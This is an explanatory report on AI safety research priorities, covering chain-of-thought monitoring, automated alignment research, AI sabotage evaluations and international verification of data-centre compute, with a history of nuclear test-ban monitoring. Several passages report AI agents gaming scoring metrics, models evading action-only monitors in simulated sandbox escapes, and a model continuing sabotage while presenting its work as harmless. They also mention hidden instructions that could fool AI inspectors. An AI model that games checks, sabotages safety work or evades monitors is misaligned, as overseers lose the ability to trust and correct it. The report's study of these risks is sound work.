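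The interpretability challenges in *AI Forge* build on each other. Researchers first develop methods for finding causes, then extend them to large models and to agents that plan and use tools. Experts now produce explanations largely by hand, too slowly to keep up with the number and size of models. Automating the work adds the risk that an AI system will write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the model works. This suggests that the research has high serial depth and should start early. Since developers may switch to another type of model, a funder can favour methods that work on several types.

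### Written reasoning is getting less reliable

Many leading models work through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, often another AI model, can read this text and stop the agent if it finds a harmful plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes this as a promising form of oversight that might not last. It recommends investing in it alongside other safety methods, and asks developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

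OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better also reason better silently, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, can give models more control over what they write. Developers use all of these methods to make models more capable, so monitoring gets harder as ordinary development continues.

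*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows that AI models' ability to reason without writing out their steps has improved faster than forecast. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people that long. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is imprecise because Astra did so well on the test, but even the low end of the full range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

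UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might get worse. The institute then tracked the properties relevant to oversight when it tested new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

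UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The models were following instructions, so this result doesn't show whether they would choose to do this on their own. The institute concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning.

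Interpretability or another monitoring method has to be ready before models' written reasoning stops being useful for monitoring them. OpenAI calls the ability to monitor its models a core pillar of its safety cases, which are its arguments that a system is safe enough, and it has relied partly on written reasoning for this. If no replacement is ready in time, OpenAI will have to delay its models or accept weaker evidence that they are safe. Developers might gain time by avoiding designs that help models reason silently, but where those designs perform better, avoiding them means giving up performance for safety, which is known as a safety tax.

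### How well do AI systems do safety research?

A late start would matter less if AI systems could do the remaining work, because a developer could run thousands of them at once without recruiting or training anyone. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this at Anthropic on a small version of a central safety problem, which is how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task.

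A small language model played the supervisor and one with eight times as many parameters played the student. The supervisor looked at pairs of chatbot answers and labelled the one it thought people would prefer, making mistakes along the way. The student had to learn from these labels and do better than its supervisor. Ideally it would do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The researchers scored each method by how much of the difference it made up:

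gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score).

For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that brings the student to 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Both figures are shares of this gap, though IFP describes them as performance improvements. In the invented example, the researchers would have raised the student's score to about 65% and the agents to about 79%.

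The agents had some advantages. They started from the human result, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, and had the researchers' code. Together they worked 800 hours, more than two people could work in a week. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues also gave each agent a different research direction. Agents that chose their own soon converged on a few directions and made slower progress.

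The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers tried only one simple version of the method and suspect they applied it badly. Still, if results on small models often fail to carry over, researchers will have to repeat this kind of work on each new generation of models.

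The agents also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it didn't need the supervisor or the student. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the test, the agents found others. They therefore recommend checking every result on entirely new data. Wen and colleagues now think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can work toward without gaming them.

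*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with people on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one AI chip. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard.

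Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of the final results doubled about every 15 months throughout.

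This kind of efficiency can speed up serial work. In *TasteVal* the experiments ran one after another on a single chip, so choosing better experiments shortened the whole sequence. But the tasks gave quick feedback, with scoring typically taking under ten minutes. An AI researcher would save much less time on a security tool that people have to run in a real data centre for six months before they know whether it works.

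The models also benefited from having a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the human experts had known how they would be scored. None of the 540 model solutions the researchers classified contained a truly new component. Neither did the human solutions, so the reason may lie more in the tasks than in the models.

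The best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. This weakness matters especially for safety, because a researcher with that habit could easily conclude that a safety method works when it has no effect.

Choosing what to study is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and scored the answers against the preferences of experienced safety researchers in 92 cases where those researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 matched their preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human expert. The experts could be wrong about which research is worth doing, but there is no better answer key for questions like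 this.

AI systems already do well at safety problems that have a reliable score, so a funder can more safely leave those for later. Work on developing good scores needs to start earlier, because many important questions, such as whether a model is being deceptive, have no agreed measure yet. Agents cannot make reliable progress on these questions until somebody finds a measure or another way to judge the work.

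### What if capability research speeds up first?

The same AI systems can also do capability research. Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI safety tax dynamics* that the necessary safety tax rises if AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, and falls if it speeds up safety research more.

A small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a developer spends 20% of its research budget on safety and 80% on capabilities, and that this one-to-four ratio is just enough to stay safe. AI then makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research twice as productive. If *s* is the share of the budget that goes to safety, the ratio of safety work to capability work is now

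2*s* / (10 × (1 − *s*)).

If capability research gets a tenfold boost and safety research a twofold one, a developer that keeps its old budget split will see its ratio of safety to capability research fall from 1:4 to 1:20. To get back to 1:4, it has to spend 56% of its budget on safety. If the boosts were reversed, 5% would be enough. The calculation assumes that the required ratio stays the same as systems become more powerful, and nobody knows whether it will.

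Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons to expect capability research to speed up first. Capabilities are probably easier to measure, so AI systems have clearer targets to work toward. Good safety research may also require philosophical skill to recognise which directions are safer, and capability research seems less likely to need that skill. Experiments from 2026 support the point about measurement. Most of the research tasks Jaffe and Sherburn describe are ordinary AI development with a clear score, while models did much worse at judging safety proposals.

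The tax need not keep rising. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is low for AI systems about as capable as people, because they would struggle to gain an independent base of power. They would need enormous amounts of compute to do leading AI research on their own, and an AI company would be watching for systems that tried to pursue their own aims inside it. By the time AI is vastly smarter than people, slightly less capable systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of how to make it safe.

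The most dangerous time is then likely to be in between, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. AI systems may already be superhuman at some kinds of research but still poor at others, so capability research could advance faster than safety research. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about this. The OpenAI incident suggests that the early period may be less safe than it looked in 2024, though Cotton-Barratt had threats to humanity in mind, and the attack came nowhere near that.

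The decline at the end is also open to question. Will Aldred, replying to the essay, gave only a 30–40% chance that a superintelligence that did what its developers intended would be philosophically competent, unless they worked hard to make it so. Aldred noted that OpenAI's o1 model had improved far more in subjects with clear right answers than in those without. Cotton-Barratt replied that building safe AI requires good reasoning about questions that have factual answers but are hard to test directly, and that developers could train for this with practice problems whose answers they already know. The systems might still be unable to answer deeper questions, such as what makes anything right or wrong.

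If the peak does come in the middle, developers should use the time before it to make safety research easier to automate, by building better measures and data for AI systems to learn from. Cotton-Barratt also recommends more political groundwork for coordinating on high safety taxes, because they are hard to bear alone. Safety work on the first human-level systems still has to continue, since nobody can do it later.

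### Who checks the AI's safety research?

An AI system that helps make its successors safe could do the job badly, by mistake or on purpose. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four Anthropic models in 297 scenarios, with each model acting as a research agent inside an AI company. Some of the research threatened the model's continued operation. None sabotaged the work unprompted, and the two most recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, almost never refused to help.

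The institute also gave the models work in which an earlier agent had already begun a sabotage attempt, as could happen in a company where several models share tasks. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where it continued, Mythos Preview mentioned sabotage in its reasoning but presented its work as harmless. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the figure was 5–8%.

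The results on how often models start sabotage are encouraging, but all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when the institute asked them to, so they may behave differently in real use. The 65% figure also depends on the models having written down their reasoning. If later models write down less of it, the same kind of deception will be harder to detect.

People have to understand and check an AI researcher's work even when the AI is honest. Baig and colleagues think automating safety research might become necessary if automated AI research moves faster than people can manage the risks. Wen and colleagues think agents could also take over the well-defined problems, leaving people free for vaguer and riskier ones. The checking is worthwhile at present, since Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than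 coming up with the ideas themselves would have.

They don't expect that to last if developers reward agents only for results. The agents would eventually produce methods that score well but nobody understands. Wen and colleagues suggest training them to do research that people can follow. Developers would do well to start this while people can still read the agents' work and tell whether the training is succeeding.

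## How can a developer or state check what a rival is doing, and how ready are the tools?

Rival companies in the same country can rely partly on the law. If two American developers accept the same limit, a regulator can demand their records and punish anyone who falsifies them, so IFP thinks domestic enforcement may be possible today without new technology. Rival states have no shared regulator. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded in an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, that states cannot yet verify rules about what each other's data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

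### What does a verifier need to establish?

Suppose the United States and China agree that their large data centres may run existing AI models but may not train new ones. Developers call running a finished model inference. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break the inspectors' job into four parts:

- The declared work is real, so chips that supposedly ran a certain model did run it.
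- The declared work follows the rule. Here, that means the model is one of the existing ones.
- Known data centres do no large undeclared jobs on the side.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre.

One weak check can undermine a whole verification system, because a cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, a cheat would build a hidden data centre and face only a 20% chance of being caught.

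Other rules need much the same evidence. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives two examples. One rule would let a developer do internal research only with a model that has passed certain tests, and the other would require training to follow agreed code and data. To check any of these rules, inspectors have to find out which models, data and code the chips used. A rule that can be checked may still not make anyone safer. A cap on training compute, for instance, becomes less effective as better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

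RAND's methods are also meant only for large operations, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Catching a small team with a few dozen chips would take far more intrusive checks.

### Secrecy and tampering

Even an honest operator has information to protect from inspectors. The simplest check would be to give them the model weights, the code and the users' conversations, but that would give a rival state everything it needs to copy the model. Inspectors could also plant spying equipment during a visit.

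Most proposals address this with hashes, which are short strings that a computer calculates from files. Any change to a file changes its hash, but the hash reveals practically nothing about the file's contents. An operator can hand over hashes of the records of everything its chips did and keep the records themselves. If inspectors later ask about one record, the operator has to produce data that matches the old hash, so it can't alter the record after handing over the hash. A sealed set of computers then checks the data and outputs only the verdict.

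Both sides then have to trust the sealed computers, which is hard because whoever makes a chip can hide a weakness in it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites researchers who built a backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. The change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

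A state that cheats while trying to look compliant also has to stay hidden. One failed attempt may expose it, whereas an ordinary hacker can keep trying after many failures. Inspectors can therefore deter a state without making cheating impossible, as long as the chance of catching it, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it would gain by cheating. This deterrent weakens if the state can blame every suspicious result on an equipment fault, such as a bad cable. A state can also practise in secret on its own copy of the equipment.

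### Measuring chips from the outside

Training and inference usually leave different patterns in a data centre's power use, temperature and network traffic. Meters can record these patterns without access to the model or any user's data.

However, operators can fake the pattern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, gives an example in which chips use 40% of their capacity during training and 20% during inference. An operator could slow training down to 20% to make it look like inference. Training would then take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a determined state might accept. Researchers have had good results recognising AI jobs from such readings, but nobody in those studies was trying to fool them.

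Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly letting inspectors see the code. The inspectors would record the exact pattern of each approved job and later investigate any deviation, so a cheat would have to imitate a much narrower pattern. But the inspectors would need to see the code again for every new kind of job, and they might have to live on site with little contact with home until the secrets they had seen were out of date.

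Inspectors can also use power meters to look for undeclared work. They estimate from the power use how much computing the chips did, then subtract what the declared jobs would have needed. If a lot remains, the chips also did something else. The estimate is rough, though. With a 5% margin of error, a data centre with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 of them for secret work without this check revealing it.

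Another option is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text answers to users but not the huge updates that groups would have to exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't need to see any code. The limit might also block images and video, and the parties would have to adjust it as training methods improved.

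### Building the checks into chips

A chip can also keep the record itself. A feature called secure boot makes it start only with approved system software, which could log every job and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Leading AI chips already have versions of Confidential Computing, and UK AISI has used it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology group, in a pilot of confidential safety tests.

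Baker and colleagues expect this approach to give the most precise results, since every other method relies on inferring what a chip is doing from outside it. Designers could also make chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue, which would make them useless in a hidden data centre. But whoever issues the permissions could also shut down a rival's AI industry, so the paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

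Anyone who extracts the secret key can forge the logs, and similar security features have been broken before. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD. Software updates can fix some flaws, but flaws in the silicon are usually permanent, so removing them could mean replacing the chips. As a rough guide, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

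### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors can also repeat some of the computations and see whether they get the same results. In MIRI's 2026 design, checking a request to an AI model works like this:

1. A network tap, which is a device on the cable connecting a group of AI servers to the outside world, copies all the traffic and calculates hashes of it.
2. The operator and the inspectors both receive the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic and recalculates the hashes, to make sure the tap isn't sending out anything else.
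3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching data into sealed computers inside its own data centre, with a description of the job.
4. At least three sets of computers re-run the job. The operator trusts one of them, the inspectors another, and a third party the last.
5. If the results match the record, software checks whether the job was allowed. Nothing leaves until all the computers agree, and normally the inspectors learn only that the hashes they picked have passed.

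If the operator can't produce the data, it fails the check. If the results don't match, somebody has to find out why.

An honest operator's results might differ slightly, because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also from MIRI, shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly. The demonstration used a model with 4 billion parameters, much smaller than a frontier system, and the software still needs to be faster.

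Exact matches are valuable because an operator could hide messages in small differences. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* limits what secret work can achieve by having inspectors test how well an allowed computation predicts each piece of output. The better the prediction, the less information the operator could hide in the output about the results of any other computation.

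An operator could try to bypass the tap, for example by sending signals by radio or through the power lines. MIRI's design uses filters and jamming to prevent this. It aims to keep hidden channels below a few thousand bits a second, because closing them completely would be much harder.

Training is harder to check than inference because it generates an enormous amount of traffic, most of which stays inside the data centre. A tap that recorded 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only samples. The alternative is to put the entire training cluster behind one set of taps. Inspectors could then re-run short stretches of training between saved copies of the model. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might design data or code to make a false training record look real. Researchers have defences against the known tricks, but no general proof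 that they are enough.

### How many checks are enough?

An operator with 200,000 AI chips might handle about 17 billion requests a day, so inspectors can re-run only a tiny fraction. Fortunately, that can be enough. If a share *p* of the computations break the rule and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of the computations break the rule, each check has a 99% chance of picking one that complies. The chance that 300 checks all miss the violations is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 95%. This doesn't depend on the total number of computations, so 300 checks work as well for 17 billion requests as for a million.

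| Random checks | Chance of a catch if 1% break the rule | Chance of a catch if 0.1% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

For this operator, cheating on 1% of requests would mean 170 million requests a day. If it cheated on only 0.1%, it would have a good chance of escaping detection in one day of 300 checks. After ten days, inspectors would have made 3,000 checks and would have a 95% chance of catching it.

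The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which computations the inspectors will pick, and that a check always recognises a violation. If checks recognise only half of violations, the 95% falls to 78%. The formula also assumes that the records are complete. No number of checks will find a job that the operator kept out of the records, which is why the taps and the search for hidden data centres matter. Sampling is also unlikely to catch rare violations, so if a single request could cause a disaster, random checks would almost certainly miss it.

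False alarms add up in the same way. If one in 1,000 honest computations fails its check because of a technical fault, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate a failed check, because a fault such as a broken memory chip might otherwise cause a crisis.

Sampling also makes zero-knowledge proofs, a computationally heavy form of cryptography, more practical. These proofs can show inspectors that a computation followed the declared steps without revealing its private data, so nobody would need a sealed room. On one existing system, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model takes a chip more than 13 minutes, but 100 chips, only 0.05% of the fleet in this example, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. The proofs can't yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026)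 argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could also provide a technical tool for verifying training. They note that no such tool exists, so rules based on training compute still depend on developers' own reports.

### AI inspectors

Re-running a computation shows that it happened as declared, but somebody still has to decide whether it was allowed. That is easy if the rule is a list of approved models. It is much harder if the rule bans a use of AI, such as covert influence campaigns, because an inspector has to understand the purpose of thousands of conversations. A human inspector who read them would also leave knowing the secrets they contained.

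An AI inspector could read the material inside the sealed computers, report its conclusion and then have its memory wiped. MIRI's draft describes one protocol in which the only possible answers are true, false, unsure and error. Each answer reveals at most two bits, but a thousand answers could reveal up to 2,000, so the parties would also have to limit the number of questions.

The operator might hide instructions in its files that trick the AI inspector into reporting no violations. Either side might also have trained the inspector to overlook certain violations. Scher and Thiergart think AI inspectors could verify complicated claims that other methods can't, but only if AI technology develops favourably. Researchers have built a simple demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude uses a chip's power, memory and temperature data to classify the chip as either training a model or running one.

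### Finding undeclared data centres

Taps and meters work only where somebody has installed them. Intelligence agencies can look for other data centres without the rival's cooperation, using satellite and infrared images, intercepted messages, informants and records of chip sales. IFP expects that these agencies would have to do much of the checking if governments made a deal before the technical tools were ready.

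A state could put a data centre underground or disguise it. It could also split training among many small sites, which developers are getting better at doing. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, which makes new chips easier to track. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and get harder still as owners resell them.

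The people who work on a secret project can also reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Any of them could become a whistleblower or a spy's source, or give an inconsistent account in an interview. To limit this risk, a state could use a small team and watch it closely, and AI systems that do the research make small teams more capable. Automated AI research is one of the main reasons for wanting an agreement, but it would also make this kind of evidence scarcer.

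### How RAND combines the methods

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods into six layers. Each is supposed to cover all four parts of the inspectors' job by itself, so the others serve as backup.

| Layer | What it observes | How it protects secrets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Jobs, as logged by the chip | Encryption and signed results | Hackable, and hard to repair |
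| Network taps | Data moving between chips or servers | Hashes and sealed computers | Analysis unsolved, and the best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Physical activity and samples of declared work | Sealed computers | Imprecise, and open to faked records |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Private reports on agreed topics | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
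| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | Agreed questions only | Good liars |
| National intelligence | Sites, messages, purchases and people | Little, since the rival has not agreed to it | Others can't easily check the claims |

RAND puts re-running and sensors in the same layer because re-running shows that the declared jobs are real, while sensors show whether the chips had time for anything else. MIRI's design pairs re-running with network taps for a similar reason. AI inspectors are one way of analysing evidence that the technical layers collect, so they aren't a separate layer. For hidden data centres, the technical layers rely on keeping track of chips or on hardware that stops working without permission.

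Imperfect layers can combine into a good system. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. The failures might well be related, though. The taps and the sensors both depend on the guards who control access to the building, so a state that could bribe the guards might defeat both. But bribing guards or altering chips also lets more people in on the secret, which gives the human layers a better chance of detecting the violation.

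At present, verification would have to rely mostly on the human layers. Baker and colleagues think states could use these with little preparation, but expect that a state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### How long would the tools take?

The estimates below come from 2024 and 2025. They are expert guesses about projects that nobody has completed.

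| Tool | Works with existing AI chips? | Estimated lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Yes | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Network taps and other devices outside the chip | Mostly | Several months at best | Harack and colleagues |
| Recognising jobs from power and similar readings | Yes | Under 2 years, then months or years to make the equipment | Scher and Thiergart |
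| Secure processor attached to each chip or server | Yes | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security | No | 2–5 years, including time for them to replace older chips | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | No | At least 2 years, plus mass production | Scher and Thiergart |
| Data centre that both sides trust | New facility | Possibly years of joint work | Scher and Thiergart |

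The estimate of several months for outside devices covers designing, building and installing them, and assumes a focused effort. Harack and colleagues say many questions remain about using such devices to monitor network traffic on a large scale, and they expect a complete system for data centres to take a few years.

Some of that time goes to steps that must happen in order. Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting a tool, then having world-class experts try to break it, and only then manufacturing it. Doing these steps in parallel would risk installing thousands of devices with the same flaw. If the experts break the tool, engineers have to redesign it and the experts have to try again, and nobody can predict how many rounds that will take. For a trusted data centre, the two sides also have to agree on a design, then build it, and then satisfy themselves that the other side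 hasn't tampered with it.

Other work is easy to start now but hard to catch up on later. Scher and Thiergart's list of mechanisms that need early work includes tracking chips and protecting model weights from theft. If someone steals the weights and moves them elsewhere, inspecting the original data centre won't show how the thief is using them.

### Add equipment to old chips or build new ones?

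MIRI's 2026 draft argues for equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, using components already on the market. It proposes that this equipment cost less than 10% as much as the AI hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre costs, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. That excludes the guards, the shielding and the computers for re-running jobs. Taps on the much faster connections inside the building would be harder and would probably have to rely on random samples. Cankaya also wrote the MIRI draft, so the two don't count as independent support for the approach.

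The main argument against new chips is that they would take too long. Scher and Thiergart's estimate implies that a chip whose design began in 2027 would become widespread between 2029 and 2032, later than the 2028 date that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic give for fully automated AI research. Even if the chips were ready sooner, China and the United States would have little reason to trust security features from each other's companies. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips.

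MIRI's design therefore tries to avoid any chip that both sides must trust. Each side checks the results on its own computers. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts with no software, such as a splitter made of two fused glass fibres that sends the same light signal to each side.

Chips with built-in checks can log what happens inside the chip, so an operator can't evade them by sending data out of the building through an unmonitored route. Because some leading chips already have Confidential Computing, Harack and colleagues think states could quickly introduce a version of it for an important share of AI computing. They also suggest using it alongside network devices, so that a cheat would have to defeat two different systems.

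A middle option is to attach a secure processor to each existing chip or server and seal both in a tamper-resistant case. Scher and Thiergart considered this especially promising in 2024 and thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. It avoids waiting for new AI chips, but both sides still have to trust the added processor. MIRI's 2026 draft advises researchers to put much less effort into processors that rival states would both trust.

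Adding equipment to existing data centres is the stronger option for an agreement in the next two or three years, because new chips would probably arrive too late. But the added equipment is far from finished. The design needs a device that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and nobody has yet built one with the fixed circuits that a treaty would probably require. It is also unclear how to install and power the taps without giving one side a chance to tamper with them. The draft lists many more open questions and includes a request for corrections from experts. Chip designers could meanwhile work on better security for later generations, since a ten-year agreement would outlast most of the chips in use when it began.

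### Who is doing the work?

In August 2026, IFP estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, and called that count optimistic. The price of equipment also limits the work. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so an ideal cluster for building and testing prototypes might cost tens of millions. Sharing equipment would help, and IFP wants a proposed US verification consortium to arrange it.

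The grants that Baker and colleagues list are small by comparison. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, gave $4.1 million for research on secure processors attached to AI chips. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced another $2–10 million for mechanisms built into hardware, only some of it for verification. Together, the two come to at most about $14 million, which probably wouldn't pay for one ideal test cluster.

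Some teams have since moved from designs to equipment. Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs some of the computations. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring devices on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. These accounts come from the companies themselves, but Lucid's devices are being tested by an independent team that has to report failures, which most verification ideas still lack.

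There is also an open-source testbed, *Fides*, which simulates a network tap for checking that a data centre only runs models and doesn't train them. Its developers built it for a plan by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would slow down AI development. According to the project's description, Amodo assessed 17 pieces of engineering work that the plan's approach to verification needs and found that four were active, six had not started, and most of the rest were not on track.

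## Has verification been built before the agreement that needed it?

Governments first tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests between 1958 and 1963, when research on detecting underground explosions had barely begun. The treaty they agreed on did not ban underground tests. By the time they negotiated a complete ban, from 1994 to 1996, scientists had been designing and testing a monitoring system for almost 20 years. The research helped, but it can't fully explain the different outcome, because by about 1970 monitoring was already good enough for a much stricter limit than governments adopted.

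### The first attempt

A nuclear test in the atmosphere is easy to detect from far away, because it releases radioactive debris and produces sound and radio waves. An underground test can trap the debris, leaving only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. In July 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests of every kind. They had data from just one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

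*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that Western experts thought existing stations could identify 90% of events of 20 kilotons or more, but only 5% of those of 1 kiloton or more. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events down to 1 kiloton. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land-based posts, which were supposed to identify 90% of events down to 5 kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, perhaps 20 to 100 a year.

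Formal talks opened that October. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new tests in Nevada suggested the network would work only for explosions of 20 kilotons or more. Then the physicist Albert Latter worked out that a state could muffle an explosion, perhaps by a factor of 300, by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. Researchers who try to break AI verification tools could face the same suspicion.

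A panel of American scientists led by Lloyd Berkner thought the muffling factor was closer to ten, and recommended a large research programme. Basic seismology in the United States had been receiving about $0.7 million a year. The panel outlined budgets of about $18 million a year to improve it, and the government provided the money. The resulting programme, Project Vela, began on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The budget for its seismic branch grew from $10 million in the first fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next, which also covered test explosions, according to Bates's *Vela Uniform* (1961). Spending on seismology before 1970 came to $202 million.

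Vela soon produced results that helped the negotiators. Better records cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and monitors would probably identify all but 10 to 15 events of that size. The United States reduced the number of inspections it wanted on Soviet territory from 20 a year to between 8 and 10. Other results made agreement harder. In December 1961, seismic data put an American test explosion 130 kilometres underground when its real depth was about 350 metres. The explosion would have counted as an earthquake under rules the Soviet Union had proposed.

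The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year, and his government said the West would use any additional inspections for spying. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The treaty did not provide for inspections or a monitoring network, so each country relied on its own instruments.

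### Good enough a few years later

By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. The experts of 1958 had hoped to recognise explosions by whether the first wave pushed the ground up or down, but background noise often hid the direction. A better method compares waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that travel along its surface. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as an explosion's.

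Seismologists could rule out about 90% of events of magnitude 4.5 or more as too deep or too far out to sea to be secret tests, and this comparison identified the rest. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. The actual number was about zero. Richards and Zavales also calculate that the network designed in 1958, which nobody built, would have been about ten times as sensitive as the United States required in 1963, although the experts who designed it could not show at the time that it was good enough.

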